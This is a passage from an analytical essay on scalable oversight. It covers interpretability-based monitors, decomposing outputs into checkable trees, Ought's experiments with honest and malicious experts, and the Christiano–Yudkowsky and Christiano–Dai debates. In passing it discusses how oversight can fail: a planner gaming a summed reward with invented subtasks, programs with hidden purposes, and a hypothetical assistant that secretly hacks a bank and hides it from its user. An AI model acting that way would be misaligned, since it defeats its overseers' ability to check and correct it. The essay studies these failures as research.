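Interpretability research therefore bears on whether an overseer could use this kind of *Z*. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an ambitious hope of reading a network as people read a computer program, and explains two obstacles to it. First, a single neuron can contribute to several features of a computation, depending on the context. Second, because a model passes many signals through a limited space, strong connections can appear between parts that never act together in practice. The paper calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They are a particular problem for anyone judging a network in pieces, because a reader who sees only one piece may think such a connection is meaningful.

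Some recent work suggests the pieces are easier to read than researchers used to think. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model. About 90% of neuron "poles" appeared to have one main job and about 7% two related jobs, which left 2 to 4% unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The new percentages are rough and depend on what counts as one job, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

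Even when individual neurons are readable, a person still has to put them together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read the fact only by looking at many neurons together, not at a single leaf of a tree.

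Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a full explanation as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to concentrate on decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these work together, but now gives priority to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. These translation tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

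This is a problem for the view that *Z* is the weights, since an overseer would then need something close to the full explanation, but it doesn't prove that such an explanation is impossible. Lindsey also gives reasons for urgency. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers may catch less than they used to by reading what a model writes.

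Translation also does less than *Z* was supposed to. It describes what is active in a network at one moment, while *Z* had to contain everything the network had learned. Translation is closer to Christiano's decoder, and researchers have now built a working version. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation, the list of numbers that make up the model's internal state at a given point. A second copy had to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

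In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, turned both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference. The method worked only about half the time, but with a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had picked up something the model was using.

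This arrangement reverses Christiano's. In the photograph example, the overseer could see both ends and judged whether they matched, and the unreadable code was in the middle. Here the unreadable numbers are at both ends and the text is in the middle. A program can measure how closely the numbers match, but no one judges the text during training, and the measure does not reward text for being readable or true. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalised the describing model for drifting too far from that starting point.

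The descriptions contain false details. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words, which gives a reader some way to check. But each description is a few short paragraphs with no further levels beneath it, so a reader who doubts a claim cannot expand it for more detail.

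## Choosing the splits, and what may resist splitting

The agents that checked the bus report missed the cost of new grid connections largely because they split the report by chapter. An overseer could split it in other ways, some of which would give both passages to the same judge.

### Five ways to divide a report

| Split by | A leaf in the bus report | An error it tends to find | An error it tends to miss |
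|---|---|---|---|
| Physical part | Is passage 4.2.3 sound? | A wrong sum within a passage | The conflict between chapters 4 and 5 |
| Claim and evidence | What shows that the present grid connections can supply 300 chargers? | A claim with nothing behind it | Contrary evidence that nobody cites |
| Criterion | Does the report compare electric buses with hybrids? | A missing alternative | Any fault for which nobody wrote a criterion |
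| User's decision | Would the council pay £10 million more for cleaner air? | A report that answers the wrong question | A false statement about the grid |
| Field of expertise | Is everything about electricity correct? | An engineering mistake in the chapter on costs | A mistake that falls between two fields |

Splitting by physical part is easy because an editor can follow the headings. Every word belongs to exactly one leaf, so the tree covers the whole text. But an argument rarely stays inside one chapter, and judges who read separate passages have trouble noticing what the whole report omits.

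A claim tree follows the argument instead. It has a main claim at the top, subclaims that support it, and evidence such as quotations at the bottom. In the bus report, the main claim is the £20 million saving. One subclaim is that the present grid connections can supply all 300 chargers, and a judge who asks for evidence will find that passage 4.2.3 offers none. The judge can also ignore most of the chapter on air quality. But somebody has to choose the evidence, and a dishonest author could accurately quote a survey of the one depot whose connection is large enough.

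Criteria can be split into narrower criteria, forming a rubric tree. The criterion "do the chapters agree with each other?" describes the bus report's error exactly, but a judge has to read the whole report to apply it. Splitting by criterion narrows the question without shortening the output, so long outputs also need another kind of split.

Only the council can say how much cleaner air is worth to it. If it would accept a loss of £10 million, the recommendation still holds despite the mistake about the grid. Splitting by the user's decisions reveals these preferences, but they don't help determine how much power a depot's cables can carry.

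Splitting by expertise would probably have caught the error most easily of the five, because an electrical engineer who receives every statement about electricity would see passage 4.2.3 and the passage from chapter 5 together. But this split can miss problems that fall between fields. If the engineer confirms that a bus battery lasts eight years and an accountant confirms that the 15-year sum is correct, neither has been asked who pays for the second set of batteries.

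Different splits miss different problems, so an overseer with enough resources should use more than one. For the bus report, it would be sensible to combine a claim tree for the main recommendation with a reading of every passage.

### Four strategies from Ought

In 2019, Ought's participants had to choose their own splits. A judge who could read only 650 characters decided which of two experts had correctly answered a question about a longer text, a music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead. Each question the judge asked produced two more answers, and a new judge had to choose between them.

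Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Participants mostly found tactics that suited the game's rules and the music reviews, but Ought wanted methods that would also work for open-ended questions. It concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on finding such methods. By then the work had produced four strategies. To see how they differ, suppose one expert says that chapter 4 supports the bus recommendation and the other says that it does not, because of the grid.

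In claim validation, designed by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into claims. The experts supply evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. The honest expert would quote chapter 5, the other would quote passage 4.2.3, and the judge would compare the two short quotations. This improves on an ordinary claim tree because one of the experts has a reason to bring up the contrary evidence.

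In Liam Donovan's strategy, malicious credences, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which aspects of each are likely to mislead, then asks for the evidence most useful for deciding. The judge can save time by skipping points on which the experts give similar probabilities. However, the malicious expert also chooses its probabilities, and could use up the judge's questions by raising a false alarm about borrowing costs.

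Christiano and William Saunders proposed always asking the same question, "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" The judge then carries it out. A misleading expert might suggest adding up the six figures in chapter 4 to see whether they come to £20 million, which sounds reasonable but gives the wrong verdict. The honest expert might suggest looking elsewhere in the report for evidence against each figure. The strategy therefore depends on people being able to recognise a good procedure before they know much about the subject.

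In factored justification, also from Saunders, experts write a complete hierarchical argument for each answer, in a standard format, before any checking starts, so they can't change the argument after seeing which branch the judge opens. But they have to write out everything, even though the judge may read very little of it. Mati Roy had a similar idea called factored explanation.

Ought thought none of the four was enough on its own. It decided to design more strategies itself and test them first on trees with a single layer of questions.

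### Who makes the splits

In these strategies people chose the questions, but Ought wanted models to choose them eventually. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split up estimation problems. To estimate the number of cells in a frog, for instance, a person might divide the volume of the frog by the volume of one cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. Current models can draw up a detailed tree on request, so the harder question now is whether to trust the tree. A model can hide an error by choosing splits that put the two halves of a contradiction in different branches.

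One remedy is to let a person's answers shape the tree as it grows. Zhou, Xi and colleagues tried this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) with people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. The user types a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and a model must turn it into a requirements document, the detailed description that programmers work from.

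The model starts with a tree of five main branches, which include the site's core functions, its business rules and the design of the user experience. At each leaf, the user answers the model's questions by choosing or ranking options, or by replying "don't care" or "don't know". The model then adds the answers to a running summary and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. It writes the document at the end.

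For 37 test cases, the researchers prepared documents based on real websites and treated each one as what the user secretly wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user. The score is the proportion of the intended requirements that a third model judged the final document to satisfy.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Questions from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
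| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, is Gemini's gain over free conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. The tree did better in every comparison. Its gain over the coding tools was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude, which a developer would hardly notice.

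Some of the gain may come from asking more questions, because scores rose as users worked through more of the tree. There is also some evidence that the tree itself helps. On the branch for core functions, multiple-choice questions alone improved GPT-5's score by 4.7%, while a version that also passed the answers through the tree improved it by 11.7%.

The simulated user is a reasonable but rough stand-in for a person. Its answers matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude could not serve as the simulated user because they would not answer "don't care" or "don't know".

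Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert to work through ten cases, and the scores again rose with the number of answers. In one case, the user wanted a tool to monitor a website's speed and answered "recommended" to two of three questions. The finished document left out the command-line tool and programmatic access that the intended document contained. People can't ask for features they have never heard of, and a user who accepts the recommended option leaves the decision to the model.

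The paper then trains a smaller model to ask better questions, using only the user's reactions as a reward. The model lost points whenever the user replied "don't care". Its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, but its score fell on two of the three branches left out of training. With an additional reward for how well the document matched the user's intentions, the average reached 0.559. The gain from reactions alone is weak support for the claim that non-experts' feedback is enough.

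For the bus report, such a system would ask the council about the 15-year period and the value of clean air before the writing began. Asking first wastes much less work than discovering afterwards that the report answers the wrong question. But each answer affects the later questions, so an early misunderstanding can spread through the whole tree. Zhou and colleagues warn of this and say that the method is not meant for safety-critical work.

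### Asking specialists what they can rule out

A cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness may still be able to rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use answers like this to estimate how often an AI system is right. They assign each of the *K* options in a multiple-choice question to a specialist in its field, then pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives the answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

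Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and let *q* be the proportion of "no" questions on which the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and each is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The system therefore fails to avoid it with probability (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Setting this equal to 1 − *q* and rearranging gives

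*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

A "no" carries less information than the right answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of *n* ordinary answers takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) "no" answers, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. Matching 100 ordinary answers takes about 386 "no" answers with four options and 70% accuracy, and 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

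The experiments follow this pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the small model GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 "no" answers averaged 77.0% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining "no" answers with ordinary ones gave 78.0% and reduced the deviation to under 2 points. The method did poorly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where "no" answers alone gave an accuracy of 10.8% and ordinary answers gave 19.4%.

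The researchers produced the "no" answers from existing answer keys, not from specialists, so the experiments test the arithmetic but not how reliably a real specialist can rule out a field. That reliability matters because the formula multiplies any error in *q* by *K* − 1. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

Yin and colleagues point out that their method does not decompose the task, so it suits tasks that nobody knows how to split. However, it measures only a success rate over many questions. If a model had diagnosed hundreds of bus breakdowns, the city could ask specialists in brakes, batteries and motors to rule out their own components, and then estimate how often the model was right. The city could not use this method to check whether the £20 million saving in a single report is real.

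### Whether sound parts make a sound whole

Human specialists and website users can only divide problems they at least partly understand. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose leaving the splits to a more capable model, called the planner. The planner divides a hard task into subtasks simple enough for a second AI system of roughly human ability, which solves and judges each one. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. Developers would keep retraining the second system on people's current judgments so the process could follow changes in human values. The paper describes no experiments.

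Nobody in this scheme judges whether the complete solution is what people would want. Mai and colleagues therefore assume that a planner that learns from feedback on the parts will also learn to combine them acceptably, which they call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis. They illustrate how this can fail with a program that books dinner for a group. The program has three functions, which ask one person for their preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. It should ask everyone, find the overlap, and book once, but a bad version books every restaurant that each person mentions before looking for the overlap. With six guests who each name three restaurants, it could make 18 bookings even though all three functions work perfectly.

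Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. The first is to restrict how the planner may combine the parts. In the restaurant example, banning loops inside other loops would rule out the bad program. The second is to keep subtasks close to the limit of what a human-level judge can handle, because very simple subtasks move the difficulty into the combining step. The third is to have a judge read a summary of the full solution, even without understanding all the details.

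These precautions are sensible, but the paper is too optimistic in arguing that a planner will find it hard to cheat because its work must pass many separate checks. The bad restaurant program passes all of them. The proposed reward also adds up the marks for the subtasks, so a planner could increase its reward by inventing extra easy ones. Averaging the marks would remove that incentive. A policy report has no program to check its final answer, and replacing that check is harder than fixing the reward.

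*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on testing AI agents, gives further reason for doubt. It concludes that testing an agent's components, the connections between them and its benchmark performance is not enough to validate it, because the behaviour that matters is a whole sequence of actions in a changing environment.

*Recursive Oversight Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way to check scientific claims made by AI. Overseers would examine how a claim breaks down into evidence, using explicit criteria for whether the breakdown is complete. The method uses an ensemble of decompositions to reduce the bias of any one model. If three models drew up claim trees for the bus report and only one included grid connections, the overseer would know to check that branch. But models with similar training might all omit it, and their agreement would be misleading. The proposal includes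 plans for experiments in formal mathematics and biology, but no results.

### The assumption that a checkable tree exists

Good splits can help only if the answer has a suitable tree. The factored cognition hypothesis is the assumption that every correct answer has one. In one version, a person must be able to verify the answer at every leaf, and to verify at every other node that the answer is correct if the answers directly below it are. The person must also never accept a wrong answer when the answers below it are right, because otherwise false conclusions could have convincing trees too.

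The hypothesis leaves open how large the tree is and how anyone would find it. An argument from the theory of computation supports a version of the hypothesis because, it holds, any calculation consists of small steps. But the number of steps may be enormous.

Even simple claims can need large trees. The claim that no other passage in the bus report contradicts passage 4.2.3 needs 215 leaves, one for each other passage. AI safety researchers have discussed a variant in which each node has a leaf containing the best objection to its answer. That one leaf could replace the 215. But a person can't verify that an objection is the best available, and has to trust that a debate opponent who wanted to win would have found it. When one researcher proposed this variant as a way to satisfy the hypothesis, another objected that it let people accept some leaves without verifying them.

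### Work that no single worker understands

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky started from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The person's kindness and honesty have no effect on the answers, because the person can't read them. Yudkowsky argued that a system built from many well-meaning agents can similarly carry out a plan that none of them understands, in which case their good intentions give no protection.

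Yudkowsky imagined workers who each live for one day, know arithmetic, and can learn algebra within that day. They have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that no everyday comparison can explain to someone without calculus. The only way Yudkowsky could see for them to do it was to execute the steps of a more intelligent program without understanding them. They would then not know whether anyone was using the invention for good or evil.

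Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but thought the trouble came from specific optimization pressures, such as a search for anything that earns approval, legitimate or not. Christiano planned to start with agents that do not contain such a search and combine them without introducing one. Christiano also expected short-lived workers to manage tasks that looked even harder than Yudkowsky's, and suggested looking for simple tasks on which their predictions differed, then running the experiment.

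Evidence since then favours Christiano on checking but bears little on inventing. The Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Aaronson reported is a tree that a program can check step by step without understanding number theory, so a verifiable tree can exist for a result far beyond most people's understanding. But the proof did not come from an organisation of workers who knew only algebra, so Yudkowsky's example remains untested. Lean also settles only whether a statement is true, and judging a plan requires someone to understand what it is for.

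Yudkowsky's other main objection, which applies directly to finished work, is that a person can run a program and see that it solves a Rubik's cube without learning whether it does anything else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A tree of criteria can miss such behavior because its leaves are usually tests for features the program should have.

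Christiano answered that a more capable overseer, with access to the internal workings of the system that wrote the program, could detect the hidden purpose, and that separate techniques would deal with rare failures. If either proved impossible, Christiano wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are a step towards such access, but they are not yet reliable. The objection therefore still applies to any method that examines only the output.

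### Skill in language that no explicit rule captures

Fluent speakers can't write down most of what they know about their own language. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has questioned many of Christiano's proposals, based an objection on this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). A translator's skill, like knowledge stored deep in a neural network, works only on the kind of input it was learned from, which is whole sentences in context. Splitting the job into smaller pieces makes much of that skill unavailable. Dai argued that the same is true of understanding what a request means, and of corrigibility, which here roughly means being helpful while keeping the user in control.

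Christiano had already accepted part of this. In a passage that Dai quotes, he proposes to "go on breaking tasks down anyway" and lose some abilities. This would leave an "impoverished overseer" able to answer only the billion most common queries. The system could later recover those abilities by learning from outside sources, including human experts.

Dai thought such an overseer would take language too literally without realising it, because even noticing that a sentence is ambiguous takes skill. Learning from human experts would bring back the original choice between large and small pieces. Large pieces might contain something that manipulates the expert, and small ones would again miss most of the skill.

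In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished mistakes from attempts to escape correction. Dai had imagined an assistant that secretly hacks into a bank to make money, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable assistant would probably avoid. The assistant would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would stop it. Christiano also conceded that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", where "aligned" means trying to do what people want. The distinction between mistakes and attempts to escape correction is useful, but it does little to rebut Dai's claim about lost skill.

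In a related exchange, Christiano tried to show that workers could handle meaning in small pieces after all. In one example, a worker is asked for a plausible meaning of the phrase "something you design for the present". The worker answers with a message containing pointers to several smaller ones. The answer is that the phrase refers to a thing, that the speaker is addressing someone who regularly designs this thing, and that the thing is for use at the time of designing it. A worker can write this without seeing the conversation around the phrase.

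Dai then asked about a full sentence, chosen because it was subtly ambiguous. Christiano proposed trying every way of cutting it in two. One cut gives "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". For each cut, one agent lists plausible meanings of the first part and another does the same for the second. Other agents then consider each pair of meanings and work out what the two parts could mean together and how plausible that is. Agents cut each part again in the same way until the pieces are short enough to interpret directly.

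Christiano noted that the full tree would be exponentially slow. The 20-word sentence can be split in two repeatedly, down to single words, in about 1.8 billion ways. But it contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words, so the work is manageable if the agents save each answer and reuse it. The more serious problem is that the tree can miss a meaning. The sentence could also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless. A good human reader might notice this reading at once, but Christiano admitted that finding it by decomposition would take a much deeper tree, probably with a search through a very large database or through nearby meanings that a writer might have confused.

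Dai also pointed out that a model may find the intermediate steps harder to learn than the task itself. Models could already learn to translate, but not to rebuild that ability from the principles of linguistics. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on amplification. A similar problem came up with a system that predicts the properties of molecules. An ordinary network might learn to do this from measurements, while a tree that explained the prediction could require a quantum mechanical simulation. Christiano replied that amplification should use whatever structure the ordinary network had found. If the network had found only a rule that worked, someone would need a separate argument that the rule was safe, and a leaf of the tree would contain a record of the rule's past success instead of an explanation.

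Dai's objection applies most strongly to Christiano's five-second snippets, and less to ordinary evaluation, where the splitting can stop at a page. Someone who reads a 460-word passage of the bus report still has a full command of the language. But some judgments need more than a page. Each of the 216 passages could seem fair on its own and still lean slightly towards electric buses, and only someone who had read many of them would notice the slant.

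### Ideas that the overseer does not have

A newer objection is that overseers may lack the concepts they need to judge a plan. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a post from March 2026, discusses AI systems that take only actions their overseer would approve of. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, a longer name for amplification.) The post describes a system that is inventing advanced nanotechnology and considers the plan "What if I try exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances?" The term is made up to show how meaningless a real plan of this kind would be to an overseer, who could neither approve nor reject it.

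The author adds that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second. An AI system doing useful work would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a model trained to imitate the overseer would have to make them. That model might go wrong in cases where nobody had compared it with the overseer. The author doubts that amplification could ever produce systems powerful enough to matter, mainly for reasons given in other posts.

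Christiano did not join the discussion below the post, but he had told Dai in 2018 that an overseer can unpack a system's compressed ideas when necessary. A commenter on the 2026 post argued similarly that the system did not start with the idea of plasma flux resonances, so either the idea is nonsense and the overseer should reject it, or the system built it from other ideas that are hopefully easier to understand. The commenter also suggested rewarding the system for explanations that a simulated person could follow.

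The number of evaluations is a smaller problem for a finished output, because the overseer judges it once instead of judging every plan the system considered. Missing concepts are a problem in both cases. The commenter is probably right that most new ideas come from older ones, but they can still be hard to pass up a tree. A judge can use the £25 million estimate for chargers without knowing how a charger works, but can't use a definition until someone explains its unfamiliar terms, and the explanation may contain more of them. If an idea normally takes years of study, the judge at the top might have to read a large part of the tree before deciding anything.

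## Having people judge the smallest parts

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that every method in this family ends with a person whose judgment can fail. Breaking an output up well is of little use if people can't judge the smallest parts. Ought tested whether they can in two experiments, in 2019 and 2020. Neither used an AI system. Instead, experts who had read a whole text stood in for a capable AI system, and judges who had not read it stood in for the overseer.

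### A reading game that did not finish

In the 2019 game, a judge limited to 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, chose between an honest and a malicious expert. The top-level question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The malicious expert could give any plausible wrong answer, but under the rules neither expert could lie about a quotation or its position in the review.

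The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question went to a new judge, who could ask more questions, so a branch ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking any.

In an invented example, the malicious expert says that the reviewer disliked the album and quotes a complaint about the singing. The judge asks whether the complaint covers the whole album. The honest expert quotes an earlier line that limits it to one song, and the malicious expert quotes a sentence that calls the album exhausting. A second judge has to choose between these answers and may ask whether the reviewer meant "exhausting" as praise. That question goes to a third judge.

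If each question is split into six subquestions, a tree has 42 subquestions after two levels and could have 258 after three. One tree in the experiment had 42 subquestions (its shape is not on record) and ran for more than two months without producing an answer at the top. By then 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. An unfinished tree gives no evidence about whether the judges' strategy works, so Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A path three levels deep needs only three subquestions.

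Ought had not shown that the game reliably led judges to the honest answer. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought decided to give the same piece of work to several people and let them vote, and to start again with much smaller trees.

### Claim trees about film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes the smaller experiment. Ought dropped the questioning and had experts write a full argument before judges saw any of it, much as in Saunders's factored justification.

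An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and built a claim tree to support it either way. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotations to show that a claim lacked support or that a quotation was out of context.

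Each tree came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim.
- At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 characters of rebuttal.
- At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim and quotations supported each subclaim. One judge might see a single subclaim with its quotations, and another the root claim with its subclaims. The second judge had to say how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true.

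The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments, of which 1,552 were at depth 2. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers into one number per step, called the step valid if the number was above a threshold, and accepted the root claim only if every step was valid (the weakest-link rule).

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
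| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision mattered most to the researchers, because they wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims. A method that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 0.51, so the 0.55 at depth 0 is close to useless. (The first two columns include two trees that had too few judgments at depth 2.)

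Accuracy seems to rise with depth, but the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth separately, they looked for the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. At depth 2, this meant taking almost the lowest judgment of each step and accepting anything above 23%. Other settings gave much weaker results on the same trees:

| Judgment used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
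|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Someone planning the experiment in advance could easily have chosen the median and a threshold of 75%. Four in ten accepted claims would then have been false, and accuracy would have been no better than for judges who saw only the claim.

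The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. At depth 2 the method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. The lack of evidence for greater depth is the most important gap in the experiment, because recursive decomposition is supposed to let people judge larger objects by adding levels. Ought did show, unsurprisingly, that a claim is easier to judge with short evidence for and against it than with no evidence.

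The judgments helped somewhat to distinguish true claims from false ones. Ought looked for trees with at least one step that a quarter of the judges rated below about 25%, and found nine among the false claims and one among the true ones. But people disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. The average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. This tendency worries me because it isn't random, and adding judges can average out random disagreement but not a bias they all share.

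The conditions also favoured the approach, because the same Ought employee wrote both the claim and its tree, and aimed for claims that suited a small tree. In an online discussion of the experiments, one commenter defended the approach, arguing that the tests were meant to support a safety argument if they succeeded, and that failure would not rule out larger trees with automated help. That is fair, but the approach still lacks the positive evidence the tests were meant to supply.

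### Context that was spread out, and evidence that was absent

Ought then studied the errors at the middle setting in the second table. Judges had accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Two of the accepted claims show different ways a careful judge can go wrong.

The first claim, simplified, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Judges could reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review could have worked this out, since one of the activists is a college graduate. But the hints were scattered, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters in rebuttal.

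In the researchers' notation, *S* is the false claim, *q* is the quotation and *t* is the whole review. The difficult cases have this pattern:

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The claim seems more likely than not from the quotation alone, but very unlikely after reading the rest of the review. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have corrected this impression. In other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could replace it.

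The second claim was about a film banned in China. It said that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. Four subclaims supported it:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

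Together these sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad to see the political statement spread. The reviewer was in fact glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because quoting a review cannot show what the review leaves out.

Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, with quotations and further rebuttals underneath, but had not tried it. This would probably have helped with both claims. A rebuttal such as "One of the activists has finished college" is far shorter than 200 characters, and another judge could check it.

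Later work also suggests that people struggle to notice what is missing. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people checked lists of claims that a model had extracted from longer texts. Their ratings of the listed claims correlated at 0.74, but their counts of missing claims correlated at only 0.58. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI coding agents. They tested the code and looked at its results, but did not obtain the particular evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

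The main cause was different for the twelve rejected claims, six of which relied on evidence too indirect for a small tree. One review praises a film about a woman by describing the small humiliations she suffers, such as when a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph is favourable as a whole, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality. An expert can't convey a paragraph's overall effect by quoting a few words, and adding more levels to the tree would help only if someone could state that effect as a claim.

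### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to training a model. They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the study is now interesting mainly for what happened to the human judgments.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds. The resulting tree is close in size and shape to the policy report's. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level to give it some context for later passages.

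Human labellers either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two written by the model. They looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and higher in the tree they also wanted broad themes instead of a list of events. For a leaf, they took about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

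For the final test, the researchers used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but their average rating was well below that of the human summaries. Labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

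Summaries of full books scored much lower than any of the separate steps that produced them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level. One error began with a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage".

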